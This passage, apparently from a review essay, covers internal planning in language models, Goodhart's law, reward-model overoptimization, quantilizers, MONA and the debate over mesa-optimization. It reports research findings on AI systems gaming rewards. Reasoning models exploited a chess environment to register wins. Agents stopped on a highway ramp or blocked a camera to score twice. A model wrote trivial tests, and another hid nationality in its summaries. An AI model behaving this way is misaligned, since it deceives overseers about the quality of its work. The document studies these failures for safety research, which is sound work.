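To measure the planning horizon, the researchers compared a code for everything the model computed while reading the prompt with codes for its final-layer state at each later token. On an artificial grammar, where most rules concern neighboring tokens, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On path-finding it stayed high, so how far ahead these models plan evidently depends on the task. For short paths, the prompt computation shared more information with the state behind the second intermediate point than with the state behind the first. The researchers suggest that the model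 works backward from the goal, as a person might.

The breadth test used problems with two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate points in common. On the problems a model solved, the test compared how much the model's computation on the prompt revealed about the correct path it did not use with how much it revealed about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that it revealed more about the unused correct path. Short paths had four points, including the start and goal, and long paths had six.

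| Training objective | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: solved | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models' activations distinguish a valid path the models don't take from an invalid one. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn that their values support only comparisons within one setting and are not an absolute score for planning, so the ratios don't show that the next-token model considers alternatives five times as much on short paths as on long ones. With 64 codes, for example, mutual information can't exceed 6 bits whatever the activations contain, and any summary loses some information.

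Neither the ratios nor an accurate probe can show that the model uses its information about the other path. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for active planning by requiring that patching this information change the output.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

Stronger evidence comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. They used a more interpretable stand-in for the network, with parts called features that each respond to a recognizable concept. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in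 advance, rather than improvising until the last word and then looking for one.

The researchers then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words before the rhyme to suit "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected a planned word of their choosing, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. In the rabbit poem, interventions worked only at the line break.

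The model therefore had at least two candidates and planned about seven words ahead. These experiments don't show how it chose between them. It may have compared the lines each word would lead to, or it may simply have used the more strongly activated word, as the Sokoban network follows the stronger path. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successes.

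Open models seem to plan less. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". The version with 14 billion weights usually wrote "an" when it was correct, and suppressing its "accountant" features made it do so less often. The smallest versions always wrote "a".

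This is planning one word ahead. In rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could redirect the larger Qwen models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary success rate of about 60%. But the rest of the line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line had. The models kept track of the rhyming sound but rarely wrote the line to lead up to it. In a few couplets, the largest model did seem to plan a short phrase such as "in the night".

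Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason models plan so little. During ordinary training, a model predicts each word of an existing text, so it always continues from the correct words, even after a bad prediction. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output makes it continue from its own mistakes, which may create more pressure to plan. They did not test this.

### Written reasoning as search

Reinforcement learning has a more obvious effect on written search. Developers train reasoning models by letting them write at length and rewarding correct final answers, so training favors whatever writing leads to those answers. The text can serve as the memory of a search. A model can name a candidate, work out what follows, note that it fails, and go back to an earlier point. In theory, a transformer that writes intermediate steps can carry out any computation, given enough text, but Saparov and colleagues'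 depth-first models are evidence that training may not find the way to do it.

Reasoning models appear to use less of this freedom than the theory allows. The models that Chen and colleagues tested at four-in-a-row wrote out lines only a few plies deep, and the deeper lines barely affected their moves. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed language models during written reasoning and similarly found that their hidden states mainly support the next step and carry little information about the whole route. A model can still solve a long problem this way if each step is easy to find from the last and it detects its errors.

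Reinforcement learning does not raise the limit on unwritten steps, because that limit depends on the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure so that ordinary reinforcement learning does not affect it, even when the training makes the written reasoning hard for people to follow. Part of a reasoning model's search could therefore become unreadable without any change in its measured depth.

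### Ten bits per token

An argument published online in March 2026 uses the layer limit to explain why language models can be so capable without seeming to optimize very hard. According to this view, a model is a huge table of shallow circuits, small computations that training has packed into the same weights. A quick, highly parallel process picks the circuits that fit the current text, and each forward pass ends by choosing one token, which adds about ten bits of selection. Nearly all the heavy optimization happened during training, so in the terms introduced earlier, this is amortized optimization with very little direct search. According to the same source, models facing a hard problem tend to try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to build a complicated new plan.

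The most a token could carry is higher, about 17 bits for a vocabulary of some 130,000. The online essay *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* gives this figure and treats everything else a forward pass computes as lost to the next one. It mentions that models store the results of earlier attention computations, but says this makes no real difference.

Critics of the March argument replied that later tokens' ability to attend to the activations of earlier ones makes a large difference. The rhyming experiments support them. The token at the planning site was a line break, which contains no information about rabbits, yet the plan made there determined the end of the line. This means that far more than ten bits can pass from one token to the next. But attention can only carry information upward through the layers, so a plan that is complete in layer 60 is available to later tokens only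 above layer 60. Attention therefore lets more information pass between tokens without increasing the number of consecutive steps.

Others objected that shallow parts can add up to something deep. Human thoughts also come from crude mechanisms and a small short-term memory, yet people can still plan. In the graph-searching transformers, for example, each layer only merges sets, but six layers together can search 20 steps ahead in graphs the model has never seen. A shallow circuit may itself perform a small search, and written steps can join such circuits into longer searches, as in the 20-step star graphs. The person who made the argument accepted that long written reasoning complicates it. The argument is more convincing as a description of how models usually behave than as a limit on what they can do.

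The author also doubted whether bits per token can be added up, and the answer depends on which bits one means. KL divergence does add up. If *p* is the default distribution over whole texts and *q* is the model's, then

*D*(*q*‖*p*) = the sum, over all tokens, of the average divergence at that token given the tokens already written.

The bits of selection at each token add up exactly, even when the tokens depend on one another. A 300-token text with ten bits of selection at every token is therefore 3,000 bits from the default.

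Bits of optimization, which measure how unlikely a result at least this good would be by default, don't add up in this way. Suppose a model reasons for 300 tokens and then answers yes or no, and by default either answer is equally likely. A correct answer scores 1 bit, even if the reasoning moved 3,000 bits. If the default treats all tokens as equally likely, a model that always writes the same word 300 times has moved about 5,100 bits and achieved nothing. The sum is only an upper limit on the bits of optimization, because if a model reliably gets a result that has a default probability of 1/2^*k*, its text must have moved at least *k* bits.

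Ten bits per token is a loose limit. A three-digit number takes about ten bits, so four tokens are enough to write down the combination of the ten-dial lock, which nobody could expect to guess in a lifetime. The limit also allows deep search. In a graph of 1,000 points, ten bits are enough to name the next point, and a depth-first search can continue for as long as the model keeps writing. Broad search takes more tokens, because a model that records many unfinished plans in its text needs tokens for each of them. Inside a forward pass, broad search is easier than deep search, because the layers can work on every point of a graph at once, but the model soon runs out of layers for further steps.

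## Experiments that search harder against a flawed objective

A search usually maximizes a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. A stronger search finds higher-scoring options, but some of them score high only because the proxy overrates them. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

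### Why selection favors errors

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate can get a high score by being good, by being overrated, or by a mixture of the two, and on average half of a high score is error. The winner among two candidates scores 0.80 on average, of which 0.40 is error. The winner among 1,000 scores 4.58, of which 2.29 is error. If true value and error vary by different amounts, the share of the score that reflects true value is

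variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error).

So as search gets stronger, the gap between the chosen option's proxy score and its true value widens. The true value still rises, as in the earlier bell-curve model of best-of-*n*, unless the proxy's errors are worse among the highest-scoring options than the model assumes.

Gao and colleagues give the example of an evaluator trained on answers among which the longer ones were always better. Mild selection picks longer answers that are in fact better, but strong selection picks answers longer than any in the training data, and at some point the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

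### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues measured how far selection can go before results get worse. As evaluators they used reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

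With best-of-*n*, the gold score rose at first and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curve is

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where zero is the original model's average. The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the proxy's flaws cancel it. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, at a height of α²/4β, and is back at zero when *d* = α/β.

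The next table compares three hypothetical proxies, with α set to 1 and the best proxy last. The number of candidates at each peak follows from the best-of-*n* formula for KL divergence.

| β | *d* at the peak | Candidates at the peak | Gain at the peak | Gain with 60,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 0.167 | 3 | about 22,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

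How much search is too much can depend on the proxy. Going from 147 candidates to 60,000 loses a third of the gain with the worst proxy, whereas with the best one, 60,000 candidates do almost as well as the ideal number.

In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the small reward models grew, while α also changed. More training data also helped, though less regularly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The researchers chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

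For reinforcement learning, the curve is *d*(α − β log *d*), which peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1). Adding a KL divergence penalty to the reward had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although this result may depend on the training settings. Replacing the 1.2-billion-weight language model with a 6-billion-weight one hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked. The larger model started better and gained less, but it did not exploit the proxy more. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it could easily have missed a trend.

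*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. There is still no equally clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats data and divergence as separate budgets and describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

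The gold model stands in for human judgment, so these curves leave out any difference between what people approve of and what they want. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

### Abrupt changes in behavior

A smooth curve gives some warning before results get worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases with little or no warning. They used reinforcement learning to train agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. To make the agents more capable, they mainly enlarged the networks, by 100 to 10,000 times depending on the environment.

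In one environment, the agent controls a car joining a highway. The true objective includes short commutes, but the agent's proxy reward uses average speed instead. Suppose there are nine other cars, and all ten drive at 20 meters per second if the agent merges. If the agent stops on the ramp, the other nine can drive at 25, which raises the average to 22.5 even though the agent's car never finishes its commute. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop. At the network size where the behavior changed, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped.

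| Environment | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell with network size | Change was abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Abrupt changes occurred in four of the nine settings, and three of those four were in traffic, so this is weak evidence of how common such changes are. The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, so a strong correlation did not rule out abrupt changes.

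The result also depends on which kind of capability grows. In Riverraid, larger networks did no damage, but longer training did with one of the game's two rewards, after the proxy and true reward had at first risen together. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It scored worse because the true reward included a political cost that the proxy left out.

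The highway reward stayed the same as the networks grew. Stopping on the ramp presumably always scored higher, but small networks failed to find or carry out that strategy. A smooth increase in ability can therefore produce a sudden change in behavior once networks become able to use the highest-scoring strategy.

Both studies used models that are now old. In a later test, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told reasoning models to win against a chess engine. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reports that models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win once they inferred that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play. Developers have since released stronger models, but the 2025 models could already do what Gao and colleagues had expected would disrupt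 their curves.

### When errors have heavy tails

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law shows that whether a proxy survives strong selection depends heavily on its rarest and largest errors. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an evaluator measures them perfectly, except that one candidate in a million triggers a glitch that adds a random 1,000 to 2,000 points to its score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates almost always has a true value near 0.999. With a million candidates, there is a 63% chance of at least one glitch, and the winner's average true value drops to about 0.68. With ten million, a candidate with a glitched score wins almost every time, and the average is 0.5, no better than a random choice.

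A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The bell curve is light-tailed. A typical heavy-tailed case is a power law, such as a 1/*t*³ chance of exceeding *t*. Doubling *t* makes that chance eight times smaller, whether *t* goes from 10 to 20 or from a million to two million.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how errors in the reward affect training with a KL penalty. If true value and error are both light-tailed and unrelated, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with almost no divergence from the original model and no improvement in true value.

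Suppose, as in the power law above, that a model's scores exceed *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and that the highest scores are errors. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 points to the average, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 points, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Both changes leave nearly all the answers as they were. If the scores followed a bell curve, raising the average by 15 standard deviations would require a divergence of at least 112.5 nats. A limit on KL divergence therefore restrains a search only if the scores have light tails.

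Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case with random text. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026, so it was not an efficient exploit. Two reward models are a small sample, and a stronger search might find strings that exploit them more effectively.

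If reward models are light-tailed, the falling curves that Gao and colleagues found need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and true value are related, because whatever earns an undeserved high score may also make an answer worse. They give an example in which light tails don't help. True values follow a bell curve, but only candidates within one standard deviation of the average have errors, and those errors have a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary candidates with large errors. As selection becomes stricter, it settles on candidates whose true value is at most one standard deviation above average.

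#### How strict is too strict?

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) asked how the correlation between score and true value changes among the top candidates. They call Goodhart's law weak if further selection becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful.

When true values lie between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law, true value and score become negatively correlated among the top scorers. For instance, suppose the density of errors falls as 1/*x*⁴ and a candidate needs a score of 10 to pass. A candidate with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10. Errors above 10 average 15, so its expected score if it passes is 15. A candidate with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9. Errors above 9 average 13.5, so its expected score if it passes is 14.5, lower than the worse candidate's.

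One rule of thumb for power-law errors is that selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire, where ρ is the correlation between the score and the true objective over all candidates. At a correlation of 0.99, this fraction is the top 14%, or 2.8 bits of selection. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, the score at that correlation stays informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion, or 35 bits. Two proxies that look equally good in ordinary testing can therefore fail at very different levels of search.

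The point at which harm begins also depends on the distribution of true value. In one of their examples, true value and error both follow power laws, the error varies 1/256 as much as the true value, and harm begins at about 22 bits. When true value is limited to the range from 0 to 1 and errors have the same relative size, the danger begins at about 8 bits by their rule. With another type of error, true value rises, falls and then rises again in their numerical results, though they warn that the calculation may be unreliable.

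"Harm" in most of these cases means losing the gains from milder selection and returning to the default average. Results fall below that average only if the errors favor bad candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but have heavier tails for worse candidates. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls without limit.

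They also simulated choosing a recommendation algorithm with a test that underestimates how much people's tastes shift toward what they are shown. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, test scores correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. The version with the highest test score had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and true value are unrelated. If the two jointly follow a bell curve and true value varies more than error, selecting harder on the score keeps raising true value, although the correlation between score and true value fades to zero among the highest scores. Their summary table lists this result for light tails in general, but the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that it doesn't hold for every pair of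 light-tailed distributions.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be large when true value is low. Strong selection then drives true value toward its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the errors have a *lighter* tail. With a smallest error of 1 and a required score of 100, the expected true value is about 1/10,000 if the density of errors falls as 1/*x*³, and about 1/1,000,000 if it falls as 1/*x*⁴. A large error is a stronger sign of a bad candidate in the second case. So knowing how heavy the tail is isn't enough to predict how much harm to expect.

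### A breaking point that nobody can locate

Maier and colleagues use these results to argue for a general limit on optimizing AI systems. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because networks have limited capacity, data are finite, and training stops before reaching the best possible weights. The objective also never captures everything its developers want, so there is always some gap between what developers want and what training selects for.

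Whether strong optimization helps or harms depends on the tails of the error in the proxy, and nobody can write down the true goal precisely enough to calculate them. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since a proxy leaves so many features of the world unconstrained. They conclude that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful, and that developers should restrict the capacity of models or stop training early enough to leave a safety margin. They extend their concern from poor results to loss of control with a further argument about systems that resist correction.

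The first premises are sound, but they show only that some error exists, and some errors merely make selection less efficient. The argument also requires large errors to be common at the top or concentrated among bad options, which Maier and colleagues support with general reasoning instead of measurement. Kwa and colleagues' tests of reward models provide weak evidence against this claim. Maier and colleagues also treat relative tail thickness as the main factor, but Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case contradicts this.

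In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar argument about extreme optimization. It holds that a slightly wrong goal may match the right one among familiar options but differ from it across a much larger set. He doesn't consider the argument airtight, because its defenders have to say much more about when and why the goals would diverge.

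Developers can learn something about the breaking point even without a formula for the true goal, because people can judge outcomes they cannot define. Gao and colleagues located the peak by checking a sample of results with the gold model, and their curve held well beyond the data they had used to choose it. Developers can do the same with careful human judgments, at greater expense.

Advance measurements can rule out common errors, but they can't give much assurance about searches far stronger than the test. The highway agents would have looked fine until the networks reached a certain size. Similarly, a search through ten million answers will almost certainly find a one-in-a-million glitch that a test of 10,000 would probably miss.

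Even if the breaking point is unknowable, a general cap is hard to justify on that basis. Without knowing where the breaking point is, no one can tell whether a given cap leaves a safety margin below it. The peak is also specific to each proxy. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, larger reward models withstood more optimization, so restricting their size would have made things worse. They also calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, collecting fresh judgments and retraining the reward model *k* times during optimization would raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k*.

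The premises support a narrower rule that developers should not optimize against a fixed proxy much harder than they have in tests, unless something other than the proxy limits the damage.

### Quantilizers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for limiting optimization power when the objective is flawed. One is the quantilizer, a design Jessica Taylor introduced. MIRI, the research institute where she worked, explains the motivation in its announcement *New paper* (2015) with the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

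A quantilizer starts from a default distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 1/8, each action in the top eighth becomes eight times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. No action's probability rises more than 1/*q*-fold. So for any hidden cost that is never negative,

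expected hidden cost ≤ (1/*q*) × expected hidden cost under the default.

If people cause a crash once in 10,000 attempts, the quantilizer with *q* = 1/8 causes one at most 8 times in 10,000. The bound holds for any distribution of the proxy's errors, including heavy-tailed ones. The quantilizer applies −log₂ *q* bits of selection, which is 3 bits here, and each additional bit doubles the bound.

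A cap on KL divergence gives no such protection. Raising the probability of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.12 bits of divergence, but makes the action 10,000 times as likely. A quantilizer that diverges by 10 bits makes it at most 1,024 times as likely.

The essay *When to use quantilization* restates two more of Taylor's results. First, any strategy that makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely has a weaker guarantee than the quantilizer, because all the hidden harm might lie in that action. Second, the quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score of any strategy that stays within this limit. For example, best-of-8 sampling also raises no action's probability more than eightfold, but its choice is on average at the 89th percentile by proxy score, compared with the 94th for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/8.

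The guarantee is useful only if the default is safe enough that eight or a thousand times its expected harm is acceptable, and if the default stays fixed. In a discussion of the essay, one participant applied the idea to teachers judged by test scores. If a school picks at random from teachers above a threshold, the bound holds for the teachers as they are. Once teachers know the threshold and teach to the test, the distribution changes and the bound no longer applies.

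The essay also considers hidden effects that can be good or bad without limit. In that case, a quantilizer might lose some enormous hidden benefit of ordinary behavior, and only exact imitation of the default gives any guarantee. If hidden losses instead have a known maximum, picking the action with the highest score may be better. The essay leaves open whether a quantilizer suits any realistic and important task.

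Long tasks weaken the bound. If an agent can make a harmful choice twice as likely (one bit) at each of ten decisions, a harmful combination of all ten can become 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by choosing one policy for the whole sequence.

A quantilizer limits how far the chosen actions depart from the default, but not how deeply the system searches when it evaluates them. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes the design as still theoretical.

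### Shortening the horizon

Another way to weaken a search is to limit how far ahead it optimizes, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) does during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn to prepare an exploit in one step and use it in a later one. MONA rewards each action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

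One experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on programming problems. The model first wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The researchers had instructed the model to write poor code at the start so that training had something to improve, and this instruction may have affected what it learned.

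In a second experiment, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then approved or rejected them from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed a Welsh applicant to an English one and kept the finances the same, the summary became more critical. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

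The third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole on a small grid, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's behavior for different horizons. The agent did the task as intended with a one-step horizon and accurate approval, but it blocked the camera when the horizon was long enough. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors it succeeded without cheating at a range of horizons.

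Here, searching deeper makes a well-behaved agent cheat, even though the reward stays the same. The horizon at which it starts cheating depends on how many steps the exploit takes, so that horizon would differ in another environment.

A short horizon doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The protection also disappears if approval depends on actual outcomes. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the loan model again learned to pass along nationality.

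MONA also reduces performance, since an overseer can't approve a brilliant step without recognizing its value. Farquhar and colleagues cite an AlphaGo move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be excellent. They recommended better monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of early 2025, and intended MONA for much more capable ones.

The experiments in this section all vary selection from outside the network, the network's size, or its training. Larger networks may search more internally, or they may only store better responses. A one-step training horizon doesn't rule out internal lookahead. Farquhar and colleagues note that models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs. A direct test would change only the search and leave the objective and the rest of the network alone. Taufeeque and colleagues came close when they made a Sokoban network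 plan further ahead, but did not test the effect of deeper search on a flawed objective.

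## Arguments for and against a threshold of dangerous search

Without such a test, the idea that danger begins at some level of internal search rests mostly on argument. Some researchers expect no clear line, because search strength increases gradually. Others expect one type of search to differ in kind from all weaker types. A third group thinks search strength is the wrong thing to measure.

### A question of degree

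The hashing game came up in a 2019 discussion between Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper that defined mesa-optimizers, and several readers. Hubinger suspected that AlphaZero's network already did some search of its own, and that it would have to do more to play as well without the tree search around it. He argued that in a varied environment, a system does fairly well with heuristics, better with some optimization and better still with more. He therefore considered whether a network performs something like a tree search to be "just a question of degree".

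Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher who took part, thought that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, so the exact location of a threshold hardly mattered to him. He suspected that if a network did perform something like a tree search, a larger network trained the same way would not, presumably because it would have room for more stored responses.

Hubinger and Shah both treated search as a quantity, but Hubinger's view implies that larger, more capable networks probably search more, while Shah's implies that they may search less. If Hubinger is right, rising capability is a warning of stronger search. Researchers could check by repeating the patching tests of Jenner and colleagues on chess networks that differ only in size. The effect of future moves on the chosen move should grow with size on Hubinger's view and shrink on Shah's.

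Shah expected such networks to have broad capabilities without a single, separate objective, much like people. Someone who wants a family, for example, may later decide that public service is more fulfilling. Shah didn't conclude that such networks would be safe. They might be more dangerous because their objectives can change, or safer because people might persuade them to adopt goals like their own.

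*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a research training program, develops the gradualist view. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move and so relies on heuristics that came from years of slower calculation. The essay predicts that networks will contain a messy stack of such heuristics with pieces of search mixed in. If so, no cut-off would separate networks that search from networks that don't. GPT-2 would do a little search, GPT-3 a little more and GPT-4 more again.

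The essay also puts dangerous planning on a spectrum. A language model that reasons step by step over a long text is at the low end. A model with a powerful memory where it can write plans and return to them is in the middle. A system that simulates large parts of the world, such as the reactions of many people to a political event, and carries out whichever plan scores best is at the high end. According to the essay, long-term planning adds more to the risk than any other ability that search provides, which makes depth more important than breadth.

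The essay predicts that networks trained on small optimization problems and mazes will not apply one simple procedure over and over, because a network without loops would need a copy of the procedure in every layer. But the graph-searching transformers of Saparov and colleagues repeat a procedure in almost exactly this way, merging sets of reachable points in layer after layer, so the prediction looks wrong for at least some small networks. The essay also warns that small networks may be a poor guide to large ones, and compares relying on them to studying how babies plan hand movements to learn how adults would plan to take over the world.

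### How a smooth rise can look like a step

The essay allows for sharp jumps in behavior even if search improves gradually. For example, if a plan has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *r*, the whole plan succeeds with probability *r*^50, so a small increase in *r* can make the plan much more likely to succeed.

| Reliability per step | Success over 50 steps | Longest plan with at least even odds |
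|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 6 steps |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 steps |
| 0.98 | 36% | 34 steps |
| 0.99 | 60% | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 95% | 692 steps |

When per-step reliability rises from 0.90 to 0.99, tests of single steps show a modest improvement, but if only complete plans are tested, the system appears to go from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

A small change in method can have the same effect. If a planner is 90% reliable per step but detects every failure and can retry once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. Its success rate over 50 steps rises from 0.5% to 60%, although it is no better at any single attempt. Real plans differ in that some steps are much harder than others, and a single impossible step keeps the success rate at zero.

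Behavior can also change abruptly when a system switches from one choice to another, as when the larger networks in the highway simulation stopped on the ramp instead of merging. Harmful behavior can therefore begin at a particular point even if search itself has no natural dividing line.

To find out what caused a jump in planning success, researchers would have to record how reliable individual steps are as well as how often whole plans succeed. If the steps improve smoothly while plan success jumps, the jump comes from multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. If many kinds of step suddenly improve together, the model has probably acquired something new.

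### General-purpose search

Wentworth thinks that trained networks could acquire a new ability of this sort, which he calls general-purpose search. It takes any goal from a broad class and returns a plan for achieving it. Such a search is retargetable, meaning that it can plan for a different goal without being retrained. A route-finding program is a narrow example, since it accepts any start and destination but plans only routes. People can plan for a much broader range of goals. Wentworth lists jobs that a colleague had to do, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting moderation rules for a website and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The colleague did most of them only once, and did them decently.

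A retargetable search can also call itself. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can search for a route to Sacramento and then for a route from Sacramento to Seattle. Each is the same kind of search with a different start and end.

Wentworth expects such a search to work largely through constraints, like a chess player who looks for threats first. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might start with the tightest constraint, their free time, and then pick the store closest to where they will be at that time. A searcher can also find new heuristics by temporarily ignoring constraints. If a maze had no walls, the best route would be a straight line, so straight-line distance is a rough guide even with the walls in place. Heuristics like this depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so a searcher can keep using them when its goal changes.

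He gives two reasons to expect training to produce such a search. The first is that training tends to favor compact solutions, and one general procedure is more compact than many special ones. The second is that a procedure that calls itself on subproblems has to accept many different goals.

If he is right, a network might acquire general-purpose search fairly suddenly and improve at many tasks at once. The depth, breadth and heuristic quality of its search on any one task could stay modest, because the main change would be in the range of goals it can pursue. Measurements of search strength on a single task would miss that change.

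A related argument is that stored heuristics become less reliable the further conditions move from those in training, so people could probably stop a system that depends on them by changing its surroundings. A system that searches can replace a heuristic that no longer works, just as a driver can compare routes when a road closes. This advantage would be greater if the system could also experiment and correct its picture of the world.

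This argument works only if the system's model of the world remains accurate after its habits fail. Training produced both, so they may fail together. A search that relies on bad estimates can do worse than habit alone, as MuZero did when it used breadth-first search.

Shah doubted that trained networks would contain a search whose goal anyone could simply replace. A good heuristic for A* search is specific to its goal, and if a network always pursues the same goal, training would presumably fill the network with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth replied that he meant a system that keeps setting itself new subgoals and so needs a search that accepts all of them. Shah agreed that a network could work this way, but still expected most systems to be tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor role. Wentworth acknowledged that people, too, mostly act on stored responses.

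General-purpose search could also develop gradually. A network might at first search only on problems its heuristics can't solve, then use search for more and more problems as it improves.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that a general language model would use different circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go. If Wentworth is right, the two should share a search component, so testing this prediction could help decide between the two views. Finding a shared component would be good evidence for his view, especially if researchers could give it a goal the network had never pursued and the network then pursued that goal competently. The Sokoban experiments did not go this far, because they changed the agent's route but not its goal.

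### The cost of searching

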